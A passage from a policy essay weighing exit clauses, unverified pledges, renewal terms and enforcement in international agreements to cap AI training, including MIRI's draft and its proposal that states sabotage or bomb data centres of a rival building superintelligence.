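An exit clause can protect a country from trusting an agreement for too long. Under the MIRI draft, a state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or put them under the coalition's control. The chemical weapons ban requires only ninety days' notice. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be difficult because one departure could set off a race, and they note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

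Requiring a state that leaves the agreement to give up its chips protects the others if it leaves in order to race, but it also punishes a state that leaves because another is cheating. An American president with good but incomplete evidence of a secret Chinese programme would have to choose between staying in and giving up the country's chips. The rule makes sense only if verification works well enough that honest states rarely need to leave.

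An unverified pledge needs a much easier exit. A state should be able to leave at short notice, without a penalty and without proving a breach, since proof of the Soviet germ weapons programme took more than fourteen years. But a cheat could leave just as easily. That is a serious problem for a training cap, because on the earlier calculation a country that had lawfully kept 10,000 chips could pass the limit within three days of leaving. It hardly matters for a ban on attacking nuclear command systems, because a state that withdrew would be signalling its intentions.

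States could also have an unverified pledge expire after, say, two years unless both governments chose to renew it. Each would then have to review the evidence instead of assuming that the old promise still held. The risk is that one government could withhold renewal to gain leverage in another dispute, as could easily happen between two governments that keep extending a trade truce by a few months at a time. States also should not sign in the hope that inspectors will come later. MIRI's plan starts with promises and adds verification in its third stage, but the biological weapons ban still has no verification system after more than fifty years.

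Defence is easier to maintain if governments fund it when they sign an agreement, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted in 1963. A law approving a pledge on AI's biological abilities could also fund the screening of DNA orders. A government that promised not to attack nuclear command systems could order regular searches of its own systems and publish how much it spent on them.

A training cap leaves a country less room to protect itself against cheating. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, which a country under a cap is not allowed to build. It could still use its existing models to find and repair flaws in its software, as the MIRI draft allows. But to be able to catch up with a rival that cheated, it would need to keep idle chips and researchers who stayed current with the field, and the rival would have trouble telling these reserves from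 preparations to break the agreement.

The MIRI draft relies instead on "protective actions". If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, and sanctions and diplomacy had failed or there was no time for them, other states could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Members are asked not to retaliate. Such attacks would be extremely dangerous between nuclear powers, and the evidence behind them might be wrong. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. Bombing a Chinese data centre on a mistaken suspicion could start a war, whereas resuming training for the same reason would damage an agreement.
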